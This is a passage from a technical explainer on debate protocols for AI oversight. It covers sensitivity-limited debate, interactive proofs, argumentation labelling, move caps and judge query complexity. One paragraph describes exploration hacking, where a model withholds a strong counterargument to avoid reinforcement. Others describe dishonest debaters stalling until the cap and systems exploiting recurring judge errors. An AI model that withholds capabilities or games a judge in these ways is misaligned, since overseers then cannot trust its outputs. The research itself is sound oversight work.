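In their example, a claim needs the support of at least 50 out of 99 papers. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be wrong about any others she counts in its favour. Bob picks one of the papers she counts at random and checks it. The smaller the majority she claims, the less likely he is to find a false statement.

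| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Fewest false statements if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one | Sensitivity, ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column gives the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, which here is 1 divided by Bob's chance. It measures the same property as stability in the prover-estimator protocol. The rules limit this value, and Alice loses immediately if she exceeds the limit. With a limit of 4, she must be able to say that at least 66 papers support the claim.

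The whole protocol is:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each of them. She loses if those answers don't imply her original answer under a rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote.
3. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above the limit, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim from step 2.
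5. After *d* levels, a human judgement settles the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

The calculation in step 3 works for any rule that combines subclaims, not just majority votes. A set of subclaims is *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would change her conclusion. Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1 and the total of all the weights, ρ, is as small as possible. He then picks subclaim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ.

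If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would change it, so the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 papers, each of those papers has a weight of 1/17 and the rest have a weight of 0. If the claim instead required all 99 papers to support it, each would have a weight of 1 and ρ would be 99, as in a mathematical proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the result.

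If Alice starts with a false claim, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim at each level, so he catches her in a single debate with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss in repeated debates is enough to reject the claim, without a majority vote. The table shows how many debates are enough to catch a false claim with 99% probability, and how many claims lie at the bottom of the full tree if every claim has 99 subclaims.

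| Levels | Debates if ρ = 4 | Debates if ρ = 50 | Claims at the bottom of the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 228 | 99 |
| 3 | 293 | 575,644 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 4,714 | about 1.4 billion | about 9.5 billion |

With ρ = 50 and one level, reading all 99 papers would take less work than the debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, 293 debates replace a search through nearly a million claims. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with one human judgement, but the debaters would first have to write out and check the full tree.

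Honesty is again a dominant strategy for both debaters, and the guarantees hold for each individual question. Bob can follow the same sampling rule whatever Alice does. Alice can still lose with a true claim if she doesn't know the answers to her subclaims or has no argument whose sensitivity is within the limit.

### Why a cleverer protocol may not help

Li and colleagues also prove that the growth with ρ^*d* is unavoidable under their assumptions. They imagine that an honest Bob and the judge work together as a single checker. The checker sees the full tree of subclaims, may question Alice as much as it likes, and can ask the human-judgement oracle *m* questions. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every point in the tree, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whatever the human judgements turn out to be, needs

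*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*.

For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, this is at least 63 questions. The proof finds a set of bottom-level claims that the checker is unlikely to ask about, but whose answers would change the conclusion if they were all reversed. A checker that asks too few questions will usually get the same answers whether or not the answers to those claims are reversed, so it can't determine which conclusion is right.

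The bound counts both the questions that people answer and those that Bob answers by predicting human judgement. So it doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human answer but Bob checks the entire argument.

The crucial assumption is that human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what people would say about a claim is to ask about that claim. The bound also assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. If the answers followed a known pattern, a checker might infer many of them from a few. Classical results in computer science achieve much stronger verification by using the internal structure of a computation. Doing so here would be like reading the program that produces human judgements, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a milder relaxation of the black-box assumption would help,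 or whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

### From a guarantee to a trained system

These theorems describe what happens when debaters follow particular strategies, so training has to produce debaters that follow them. Li and colleagues argue that this is easier when honesty is a dominant strategy, because neither debater has to keep adapting to the other to find its best strategy. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, Bob's best strategy can change in complicated ways whenever Alice's does.

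Even a dominant strategy has no effect if a debater never tries it. A system might avoid a high-reward strategy because trying it would lead training to reinforce it, a problem Buhl and colleagues call exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about. They suggest looking for contexts in which a model answers differently than usual, which could reveal what it has been withholding. UK AISI says it doesn't yet know how to reliably rule out exploration hacking.

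### Doing without the opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether the second debater is needed. They object that debate requires two systems with equal abilities and suitable incentives, at least one of which is truthful. The objection about equal abilities is weaker against protocols such as doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can beat a far more powerful opponent, provided it can carry out the honest strategy. The objection about truthfulness is harder to answer, because the guarantees assume an honest debater and training may not produce one.

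Their alternative is an *interactive proof*, in which a single system, the prover, tries to convince a verifier. Powerful interactive proofs have existed for decades, but most need a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, including every step that would call on human judgement. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient method of this kind works for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the box being right, the verifier has to check them all.

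They therefore restrict the problem. One of their methods requires a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers from the black box are wrong. It works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole task and records every question for human judgement, along with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
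2. It uses an existing cryptographic method to prove that the task, with those recorded answers, gives the result it has stated.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier checks each one against human judgement.

If ε is 1%, the verifier checks 200 entries, whether the record contains ten thousand or ten million. If more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the 200 checks all miss them at most about 13% of the time, and repeating the process lowers that chance. This version is secure only against provers with realistic computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues give another version that is secure against unlimited provers but needs more checks when some questions depend on the answers to others.

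Robustness and low sensitivity both mean that a few errors can't change the conclusion, but robustness concerns the *true* answers and has to hold for every input. If 49 of the 99 papers really support a claim, the prover needs to falsify only one entry to reach a majority of 50, and a random check has only a 1 in 99 chance of finding it. Bob can judge sensitivity from Alice's own statements, which show him that a majority of 50 is too fragile.

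The verifier could fix this example by requiring 66 supporting papers in the record instead of 50. The prover would then have to falsify at least 17 entries, which random checks would soon find. But the verifier would also reject true claims supported by only 50 to 65 papers, just as the debate protocol does with a limit of 4, so close cases are difficult even without an opponent.

Chen and colleagues' other method drops the robustness requirement and needs only one question to the black box. The answers must come from a low-degree polynomial, a formula so constrained that two different ones agree at very few points. Comparing answers at one random point will therefore almost certainly expose a false record. A database can be put into this form, but it is hard to see how human judgement could be.

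| Approach | What the argument or task must be like | What the systems must be able to do | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubly-efficient debate** | Short enough to write out in full, in steps a person can judge | Both debaters predict human judgement on every step | Honesty is dominant; holds for each question |
| **Prover-estimator debate** | Stable, with few subclaims at each level | Alice answers every subclaim; Bob gives probabilities suited to Alice's strategy | Stackelberg equilibrium; holds on average over questions |
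| **Fractional-block-sensitivity debate** | Sensitivity of at most ρ at each level | Alice answers every subclaim; Bob calculates the sensitivity and samples | Honesty is dominant; each debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* |
| **Single-prover proof, robust version** | Fixed in advance, with a result that survives a small fraction of wrong answers | The prover completes the task and its cryptographic proof | Holds for each question against any prover with realistic computing power |

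Having to fix the task in advance is a real restriction. In both recursive debate protocols, Alice can choose how to break down a claim as the debate proceeds, but in a single-prover proof, the verifier needs a description of the entire computation before it starts, even if the computation would take far too long to run. Chen and colleagues leave open how to handle tasks that people want an AI system to perform but don't know how to describe in this way. They also have not yet determined which realistic tasks are robust enough for their method.

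## What can a fixed number of moves settle?

Debate verdicts match grounded labels when the debaters can continue until one of them has no reply. In practice, someone has to cap the debate at a fixed number of moves. The verdict of a capped debate can depend on that limit as well as on the arguments.

### How many moves an argument needs

Formal argumentation has a measure of how long a dispute takes to settle, the min-max number. In the grounded labelling, two rules determine it:

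- An "in" argument gets 1 plus the largest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has no attackers.
- An "out" argument gets 1 plus the smallest number among its "in" attackers.

Undecided arguments never receive a finite number, so we can treat their numbers as infinite. In the holiday chain, the expedited service gets 1, the passport objection 2, Bali 3 and Alaska 4. "In" arguments always have odd numbers and "out" arguments even ones.

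The rules alternate between the largest and the smallest number because the two sides have opposite goals. Caminada and Dunne describe two players tracing a path back to an unattacked argument. The player who chooses the "in" arguments tries to keep the path short, while the other, who chooses the "out" arguments, tries to make it long.

In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers and colleagues proved that min-max numbers measure the length of optimal play in the win-move game. In optimal play, a player who can win does so as fast as possible, and a player who is bound to lose delays as long as possible. They count only the moves of the token, so a game that starts from an argument numbered *m* lasts *m* − 1 moves. In a debate, the opening argument also counts as a move, so the debate lasts *m* moves. A debate about Bali takes three moves and one about Alaska takes four.

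The numbers also work in graphs with cycles. Both papers use an example with eight arguments:

**a → b → c → e, h → b, d → e, e ⇄ f, g ⇄ h**

| Argument | Attackers | Grounded label | Min-max number |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | in | 1 |
| b | a, h | out | 2 |
| c | b | in | 3 |
| d | none | in | 1 |
| e | c, d, f | out | 2 |
| f | e | in | 3 |
| g | h | undecided | infinite |
| h | g | undecided | infinite |

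Suppose the first debater opens with e. The opponent can win immediately by playing d. Playing c also wins, but takes two moves longer, because the first debater answers with b and the opponent must then play a rather than h, since g and h can attack each other forever. The opponent can also safely play f, but the only reply to f is e again, so an opponent who always plays f will never win or lose.

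In a preferred labelling, g may be "in" and h "out". Then g's number would have to be one more than h's, and h's one more than g's, which is impossible with finite numbers. Caminada and Dunne therefore define strong admissibility for labellings by requiring all the numbers to be finite.

Bowers and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds every label and number in time proportional to the number of arguments plus the number of arrows. They adapted it from a method that game theorists had used since at least the 1960s.

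1. Count the attackers of each argument, and set *k* to 1.
2. Label every argument with no remaining attackers "in" and give it the number *k*.
3. Label every argument that these attack "out" and give it the number *k* + 1.
4. Delete all the arguments just labelled, and lower the counts of the arguments they attacked.
5. Raise *k* by 2 and return to step 2. Stop when every remaining argument has an attacker, and label those arguments undecided.

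In the example, the first round gives a and d the number 1, and b and e the number 2. Deleting these four leaves c and f without attackers, so the second round gives both the number 3. Only g and h remain. The algorithm is fast because it never rereads arrows it has dealt with. On a chain of a million arguments, it needs a few million steps, while a procedure that reread every arrow on each pass would need about half a million passes and 500 billion checks.

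Each round corresponds to one application of the characteristic function F, which returns the arguments that a set defends. Caminada and Dunne's proof that the numbers exist shows that an "in" argument numbered *m* first appears at step (*m* + 1)/2 of applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. An "out" argument numbered *m* first has an accepted attacker at step *m*/2. Bali, for instance, is numbered 3, so it first appears at step 2.

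An argument that wins in a few moves can still take a lot of checking. Suppose a debater can answer an objection in two ways. The first answer has three attackers, each with an immediate rebuttal, so it wins within three moves. The second begins an unbranched chain of five arguments, so it takes five moves. The first answer is better in a debate because it wins sooner, but verifying the whole case for it means checking seven arguments instead of five. Bowers and colleagues give a similar example and conjecture that finding the smallest explanation is hard in general, although finding the fastest win is easy.

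### When the debate stops after *n* moves

The following result is a derivation from these numbers, not a published theorem. The debaters still reply directly and play optimally, and the judge still recognises exactly the real attacks. But now the debate also ends after *n* moves, and the last unanswered argument stands, so the debater who made it wins. Both debaters know the limit. Then:

- If the opening argument's number is *n* or less, the verdict is right. The first speaker wins if the argument is "in" and loses if it is "out".
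- If its number is greater than *n*, or infinite, the debater entitled to move *n* wins.

To prove this, let X be any argument a debater has just played, and let *r* be the number of moves left, including X. We show by induction on *r* that if X's number is at most *r*, X's speaker wins exactly when X is "in", and that otherwise X's speaker wins exactly when *r* is odd. When *r* is odd, X's speaker is entitled to the final move.

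If *r* = 1, the debate ends with X, so X's speaker wins. This agrees with the claim, because an argument numbered 1 is always "in", and 1 is odd. For larger *r*, suppose the claim holds with *r* − 1 moves left.

- **X is "in" and its number is at most *r*.** All its attackers are "out" with numbers of at most *r* − 1, so whichever one the opponent plays will lose.
- **X is "out" and its number is at most *r*.** It has an "in" attacker whose number is at most *r* − 1, and the opponent wins by playing that.
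- **X's number exceeds *r*, and *r* is odd.** Since *r* − 1 is even, an attacker could win only by being "in" with a number of at most *r* − 1. But that would make X "out" with a number of at most *r*. So X's speaker wins.
- **X's number exceeds *r*, and *r* is even.** If all X's attackers were "out" with numbers of at most *r* − 1, X would be "in" with a number of at most *r*. So X has an attacker for which this is not true. The opponent wins by playing it, because *r* − 1 is odd.

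The result follows by letting X be the opening argument and *r* be *n*. In the four-argument holiday graph, Alaska is "out" and its number is 4.

| Cap | Arguments played | Last speaker | Verdict on Alaska | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alaska | Alice | stands | no |
| 2 | Alaska, Bali | Bob | defeated | yes, but only because Bob speaks last |
| 3 | Alaska, Bali, passport objection | Alice | stands | no |
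| 4 | Alaska, Bali, passport objection, expedited service | Bob | defeated | yes |
| 5 | The same four, because Alice has no reply | Bob | defeated | yes |

Once the cap reaches 4, raising it further can't change the verdict on Alaska. Below 4, the verdict depends only on whether the cap is odd or even, as it does for every argument whose number exceeds the cap. These arguments are all accepted if the cap is odd and rejected if it is even, whatever their labels.

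The cap also changes which moves are good. In the eight-argument example, c, d and f all attack e and are all "in", and without a cap the opponent can play any of them and still win. With a cap of three moves, only d wins. The first speaker can answer c with b, or answer f by repeating e, and the opponent then has no moves left to reply. A sound objection can therefore lose because defending it takes too long, and a debater with a bad case has a reason to choose the slowest available line of attack.

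Trying caps of different lengths can reveal this effect. *On the Structure of Game Provenance and its Applications* (Bowers, Xia and Ludäscher, 2024) describes a standard way of solving the win-move game using two series of sets. One series grows until it contains exactly the won positions, and the other shrinks until it contains exactly the won and drawn ones. Capped debates produce the same two series. An opening argument that loses under an odd cap is certainly "out", and more of the "out" arguments lose as the odd cap rises. Under an even cap, every "out" argument loses, but so do some others, and fewer of those others lose as the even cap rises.

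So if an opening argument gets the same verdict under two consecutive caps, the verdict is right. For Alaska this first happens with caps of 4 and 5. An undecided argument wins under every odd cap and loses under every even one. An argument labelled "in" or "out" but with a large number also alternates this way until the caps are high enough. The test works only if the debaters play optimally under both caps, since if they overlook the same objection both times, the verdicts will match but be wrong.

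### An argument that no cap can settle

In a finite graph, a cap on moves equal to the number of arguments is always high enough to settle any argument that is "in" or "out". In optimal play the min-max number falls by one with each move, so no argument comes up twice. In an infinite graph, an argument can be "in" and win every uncapped debate even though no cap is high enough to settle it.

*ω-Groundedness of argumentation and completeness of grounded dialectical proof procedures* gives an example with an infinite sequence of arguments, Y₀, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, each attacking the next. Every odd-numbered one also attacks another argument, X.

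Nothing attacks Y₀, so Y₀ is "in", Y₁ is "out", Y₂ is "in", and so on along the row. All of X's attackers are "out", so X is "in". If the opponent attacks X with Y₁, the proponent replies with Y₀ and wins in three moves. If the opponent chooses Y₃, the debate takes five moves, and if the opponent chooses Y₉₉₉, it takes 1,001. The proponent wins each of these debates if it runs to the end. But the opponent can always choose an attacker that makes the debate longer than the cap. If the cap is even, the opponent then makes the last move and X loses.

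X has no finite min-max number because its attackers are numbered 2, 4, 6 and so on, with no largest number. It also never appears when we apply F repeatedly to the empty set. Each application adds one more even-numbered Y, and X appears only if we first collect the results of all the finite steps and then apply F once more. A framework is *ω-grounded* if this never happens, so that every argument in the grounded extension appears after some finite number of steps. (The letter ω stands for the first infinite ordinal number.)

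A minimal defence of an argument is a set of arguments that defends it but would not if it lost any member. The paper proves that if all minimal defences are finite, leaving aside arguments that attack themselves, the framework is ω-grounded and the problem cannot arise. X fails this condition because defending it takes all the even-numbered Ys. The condition covers the case Prakken noted, in which each argument has finitely many attackers, since a minimal defence then needs at most one reply to each attacker.

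The paper's introduction describes the two properties as equivalent, but its theorem proves only that the condition is sufficient. A simple case shows that it isn't necessary. Suppose an argument has infinitely many attackers, and each attacker has its own unattacked rebuttal. Every minimal defence is infinite, yet any debate about the argument ends in three moves. Debates can therefore have a fixed maximum length even when there are infinitely many objections, as long as there is a limit on how long the answers take.

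Many practical systems build their arguments from rules, as a logic program does. The paper proves that such a system meets the condition if only finitely many rules lead to each conclusion. Each acceptable argument then has a cap high enough for it, though there may be no single cap high enough for all of them. The row of Ys on its own contains every min-max number.

### Disputes too large to draw

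The labelling algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so it is impractical when the graph is too large to write down. If each move is a 100-bit statement, a debater has 2¹⁰⁰ possible replies at every turn. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to work out what a judge could learn from a single debate, which is one path through the tree of possible moves.

They replaced the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H, whose running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length. H reads the question *q* and the statements, then answers yes or no. Alice wants a yes and Bob wants a no. The last statement no longer stands automatically, because H can reject it. In the table, ∃*x* means "there is a statement *x*" and ∀*y* means "for every statement *y*".

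| Moves | Alice can force a win if | Questions this can settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂, level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy |
| *n* | ∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … H(*q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Σₙ, level *n* |
| Polynomially many | the same, with the number of moves growing with the question | PSPACE |

One level 2 question is whether any shorter logical formula always gives the same result as a given one. If the given formula has 50 true-or-false inputs, a judge who saw only Alice's shorter formula might have to compare the two on 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. If Alice's formula is wrong, Bob can use a second move to name a combination on which the two differ, and the judge only has to evaluate both formulas on that combination.

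An *n*-move debate reaches level *n* by definition. Σₙ consists of the questions we can write in the form in the table, with *n* alternating choices of polynomial length and a polynomial-time check. Alice's choices correspond to "there is" and Bob's to "for every", so Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the statement is true.

In this version Alice always defends a yes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes debates in which the proposer first chooses yes or no and then defends that answer. The proposer then needs a winning strategy for whichever answer is correct, so both the question and its opposite must belong to the relevant level.

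Most complexity theorists expect each extra move to let the judge settle harder questions, but nobody has proved this. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P, and the judge would in principle need no debate to settle any question that a fixed number of moves can settle. If any two neighbouring levels are equal, all the higher levels are equal to them too.

When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE can be settled this way, given a suitable judge and number of moves. Debate can't settle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer can work out who wins with polynomial memory by exploring the debate tree one path at a time and reusing the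 memory. Problems in PSPACE include finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and computing the result of a simulation that runs for exponentially many steps but uses only a polynomial amount of memory.

### Making a long argument shallow

Irving and colleagues use the problem of counting the primes up to a very large number to explain how a short debate could settle a question about an exponentially long calculation. Alice states the total and how it divides between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until one number is left. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up at each stage, then tests whether the remaining number is prime.

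Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes below 16. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, and 3 in 8 to 15 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 in 8 to 11, and 2 in 12 to 15 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 in 12 to 13, and 1 in 14 to 15 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 for 14, and 1 for 15 | 15 |

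Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, so she loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't have removed it, because her figures have to add up. If she had given the right total and divided it honestly, every count would have been correct and Bob would have had no error to expose.

This debate takes two moves for each halving, so 16 numbers take eight moves. A debate about the first million or so numbers takes 40 moves, and one about all numbers of up to 100 digits takes 666.

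The same method works for any long sequence of steps if a short statement can summarise the position halfway through. Alice can state where a simulation will be at its midpoint, Bob can say which half contains the mistake, and they can repeat this until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that their version works only for deterministic simulations.

Halving could also shorten a dispute with a large min-max number. In an unbranched chain of a million attacks, the last argument to be settled has a min-max number of about a million, because each move can only attack the move before. But if Alice may also state the label of the argument halfway along, she and Bob can narrow their disagreement to one attack in about 40 moves. So the number of moves a dispute needs depends on what the protocol lets the debaters say, as well as on how the arguments attack each other.

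The difficulty is that the debaters have to know the answers. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs the correct count for every range that Bob might choose, and an honest Bob needs to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues cite a best known method that, for numbers of up to *k* bits, takes slightly more than 2^(*k*/2) steps. For 100-digit numbers, that is over 10⁵⁰ steps. If Bob has to guess at each halving, and only one of a million numbers is wrong, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million. (That agrees with Li and colleagues' result that the cost grows exponentially with the depth of recursion when debaters can't locate the error.)

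Lechner and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that a winning strategy may exist that nobody can find. They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, because ordinary or quantum computers can probably simulate any physical device efficiently. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, they think it has probably learned patterns in the cases that nature produces.

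They therefore study debaters that don't know the judge's rule in advance and must learn it from verdicts. Wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. For any fixed number *d* above 1, they construct a problem that a learner can master with at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is correct. If *k* verdicts may be wrong, any learner can be forced to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, *k* wrong answers lead to about *k* mistakes plus a smaller term. They also find problems that adversarial debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters can learn after a fixed number of mistakes. The adversarial game that best checks an answer may therefore be a poor way to teach a system to find it.

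### How much does the judge have to read?

A debate with polynomially many moves may still be far too long for a person to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how much of such a debate the judge can skip. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict under optimal play. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones.

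Their main method has the debaters do the judge's work. It assumes that the judge's procedure is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one.

1. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
2. Alice writes out what the judge's circuit would calculate from the transcript, giving the value of every gate.
3. Bob accepts this, points to a gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, or points out that the final value goes against Alice.
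4. The judge reads which gate Bob chose, then checks that gate's value and its two inputs.

If Alice has calculated honestly, Bob can't find a faulty gate. If the circuit would have decided against her, she must either admit it in the final value or falsify a gate. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, mostly to read the gate's position. A circuit with a million gates needs 23 bits, including 20 for the position, and one with a trillion gates needs 43.

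When the judge runs in polynomial time, the number of gates is polynomial in the question's length, so the judge needs to read only a logarithmic number of bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so the questions a judge can settle by reading a logarithmic number of bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the help of a short set of notes that may depend on the question's length but not on its content.

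The judge can't do much better. Each bit the judge reads can determine which position to read next, but the possible paths for a judge who reads ℓ bits include fewer than 2^ℓ positions in total. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits in the question, each bit must lie on some path, so ℓ must be at least log₂ *n*, or 20 for a question of a million bits. Choosing positions at random hardly helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

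The paper concludes that a million-bit question needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem. That is slightly too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum, and the number the method actually uses depends on the size of the judge's circuit. But proving that a particular problem needs many more would be difficult. If someone showed that a problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 queries, they would also have shown that any circuit for that problem has at least 8*n* gates. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

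Only the judge has less work to do. Alice may have to write out a trillion gate values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. In the proofs, both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the logarithmic bound holds when that power is limited.

The method also requires everyone to know the judge's circuit. Alice can't write out the gates of a human judge's reasoning, and Bob can't point to a faulty one. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by treating each human judgement as a single step.

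## What should the verdict be when the moves run out?

When a debate reaches its cap on moves, the judge has heard only some of the arguments the debaters could have made. Anyone who has to act before they have finished thinking faces the same problem. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock calls a conclusion *justified* if it survives all the reasoning someone has done so far, and *warranted* if it would survive all the reasoning they could ever do from the same information.

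Suppose the holiday debate stops after three moves. Alice has said that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob has not yet mentioned the expedited service. The judge is justified in choosing Alaska, but the choice isn't warranted given everything the debaters know between them, because Bob has a good reply. A judge who correctly labels the arguments heard so far learns only which choice is justified.

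Pollock explains why nobody can wait for warrant. Before accepting a conclusion, a careful reasoner might want to confirm that logic alone doesn't refute it. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", a program can list every provable statement, but no program can list all the unprovable ones. A reasoner who waits for proof that no refutation exists may therefore wait forever. Pollock concludes that people and machines have to act on justified beliefs and retract them when further reasoning turns up a problem. This is sensible advice for a solitary thinker, but in a debate one side may benefit if the judge stops at a particular point, and can plan for that.

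An early test by Pollock shows how unreliable the first stages can be. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty describe how the test sorts arguments by levels. Every argument that doesn't defeat itself is in at level 0. At each later level, an argument is in if none of its attackers was in at the level before. An argument is ultimately undefeated if, from some level on, it is always in. Alaska is in at level 0, not in at level 1, in again at level 2, and not in from level 3 on.

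These are also the verdicts on Alaska in debates capped at one, two, three and four moves, if the last unanswered argument stands. The match holds for any argument. Its speaker wins a debate of *n* + 1 moves exactly when none of its attackers would win a debate of *n* moves, and this is Pollock's rule for level *n*. Dung proved that the test gives the grounded extension when no argument defeats itself, but the earlier levels may differ from it.

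### One unfinished debate, several verdicts

The table shows the verdict on Alaska under different rules if the holiday debate stopped after two, three or four moves. The correct verdict is "defeated". Alice has no reply to the fourth move, so she concedes at that point if asked.

| Rule | After 2 moves | After 3 moves | After 4 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last unanswered argument stands | defeated | stands | defeated |
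| Undecided unless a debater concedes | undecided | undecided | defeated |
| Alice loses unless Bob concedes | defeated | defeated | defeated |
| Bob loses unless Alice concedes | stands | stands | defeated |
| The judge assesses the last argument, correctly | defeated | defeated | defeated |
| The judge assesses the last argument, wrongly | stands | stands | stands |
| DF-QuAD score, base scores 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |

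The rule that the last unanswered argument stands is based on Pollock's idea of justification. It fails when a good reply exists but the debater had no time to make it. The debater with the final move gains from delay, because they win any dispute that runs past the move limit. If both debaters write simultaneously, neither has the last word alone. The debates in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had two simultaneous turns, for a total of four moves.

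If the verdict is "undecided" when the moves run out, a debater can win only by leaving the other with no reply. Every win is then correct, provided the debaters are strong and the judge recognises the real attacks. But the judge also withholds a verdict on arguments that a longer debate would settle, which helps the debater who would have lost. Under a cap of three moves, for example, Alice can get a draw by raising the passport, even though Bob could answer her if he had another move.

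Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) defends withholding belief when the arguments are tied. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, he thinks it would be irrational to believe one over the other. He treats the question of what to *do* separately. Someone with two equally good picnic sites should choose one at random. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may do better to treat neither, if the wrong treatment would be dangerous. So a judge can return "undecided" and the traveller can still book a holiday. But Pollock's argument doesn't quite cover the unfinished debate, because the arguments heard after three moves favour Alaska. The only reason to withhold judgement is the suspicion that Bob had more to say.

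With good players, a burden of proof limits the judge to one kind of mistake. If Alice has the burden, the judge accepts Alaska only when Bob runs out of replies. The judge will never accept a bad proposal but will reject good ones that take too long to defend, so Bob gains from delay. If Bob has the burden, Alice gains from delay, and the judge will accept bad proposals that take too long to refute. The choice of who has the burden can depend on which mistake would be worse.

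The judge could also assess the last argument directly and work backwards. After three moves, a judge who looked up passport services would discover the expedited one, reject Alice's objection and reach the right verdict. In an example from Kovařík and Carey, two debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge may inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a particular pixel, which the judge then inspects. If the debate had stopped earlier, the judge would have had to tell an ear from a collar without seeing the picture.

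Since one mistake reverses the labels of all the earlier arguments in the chain, a dishonest debater gains by stalling until the moves run out at a point the judge will probably get wrong. An honest debater usually wants more moves, so that the dispute can reach something the judge can check.

### Stopping at random

A protocol can hide which move will be the last by stopping at random. Suppose the holiday debate has a 10% chance of ending after each move, and the last unanswered argument stands. Alaska wins if the debate stops after the first or third move, which has a probability of

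0.1 + (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 18.1%.

With a 50% chance of stopping after each move, Alaska would win 62.5% of the time. If the replies never ran out, the first speaker would win with probability 1/(2 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of stopping. When *p* is 10%, that probability is 52.6%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

Neither debater can now save a bad argument for the final move. But the loser still gains by choosing a slow line of attack, because the debate may end before the decisive reply. At a 10% chance of stopping, a reply due at move 4 arrives 73% of the time, and one due at move 20 arrives only 14% of the time. (Demski's scheme in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* also stops at random, but scores each move separately and penalises defeated ones.)

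Some researchers would judge all these rules by a different standard. Loui argued in *Process and Policy* (1992) that rules for disputes are a suitable basis for reasoning when resources are limited and a reasoner has to search for arguments one after another. In *Formalizing the procedural layer*, Prakken summarises a related view, that a decision is rational if a fair and effective procedure produced it. On this view, the verdict for Alaska after three moves could be both rational and wrong. A rational verdict may be enough for a court or a committee, which has to close the case at some point. But a developer who rewards AI systems according to the verdicts also needs the verdicts to be correct, because the systems will learn to exploit any recurring mistake.

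### Why a steadier score isn't a truer one

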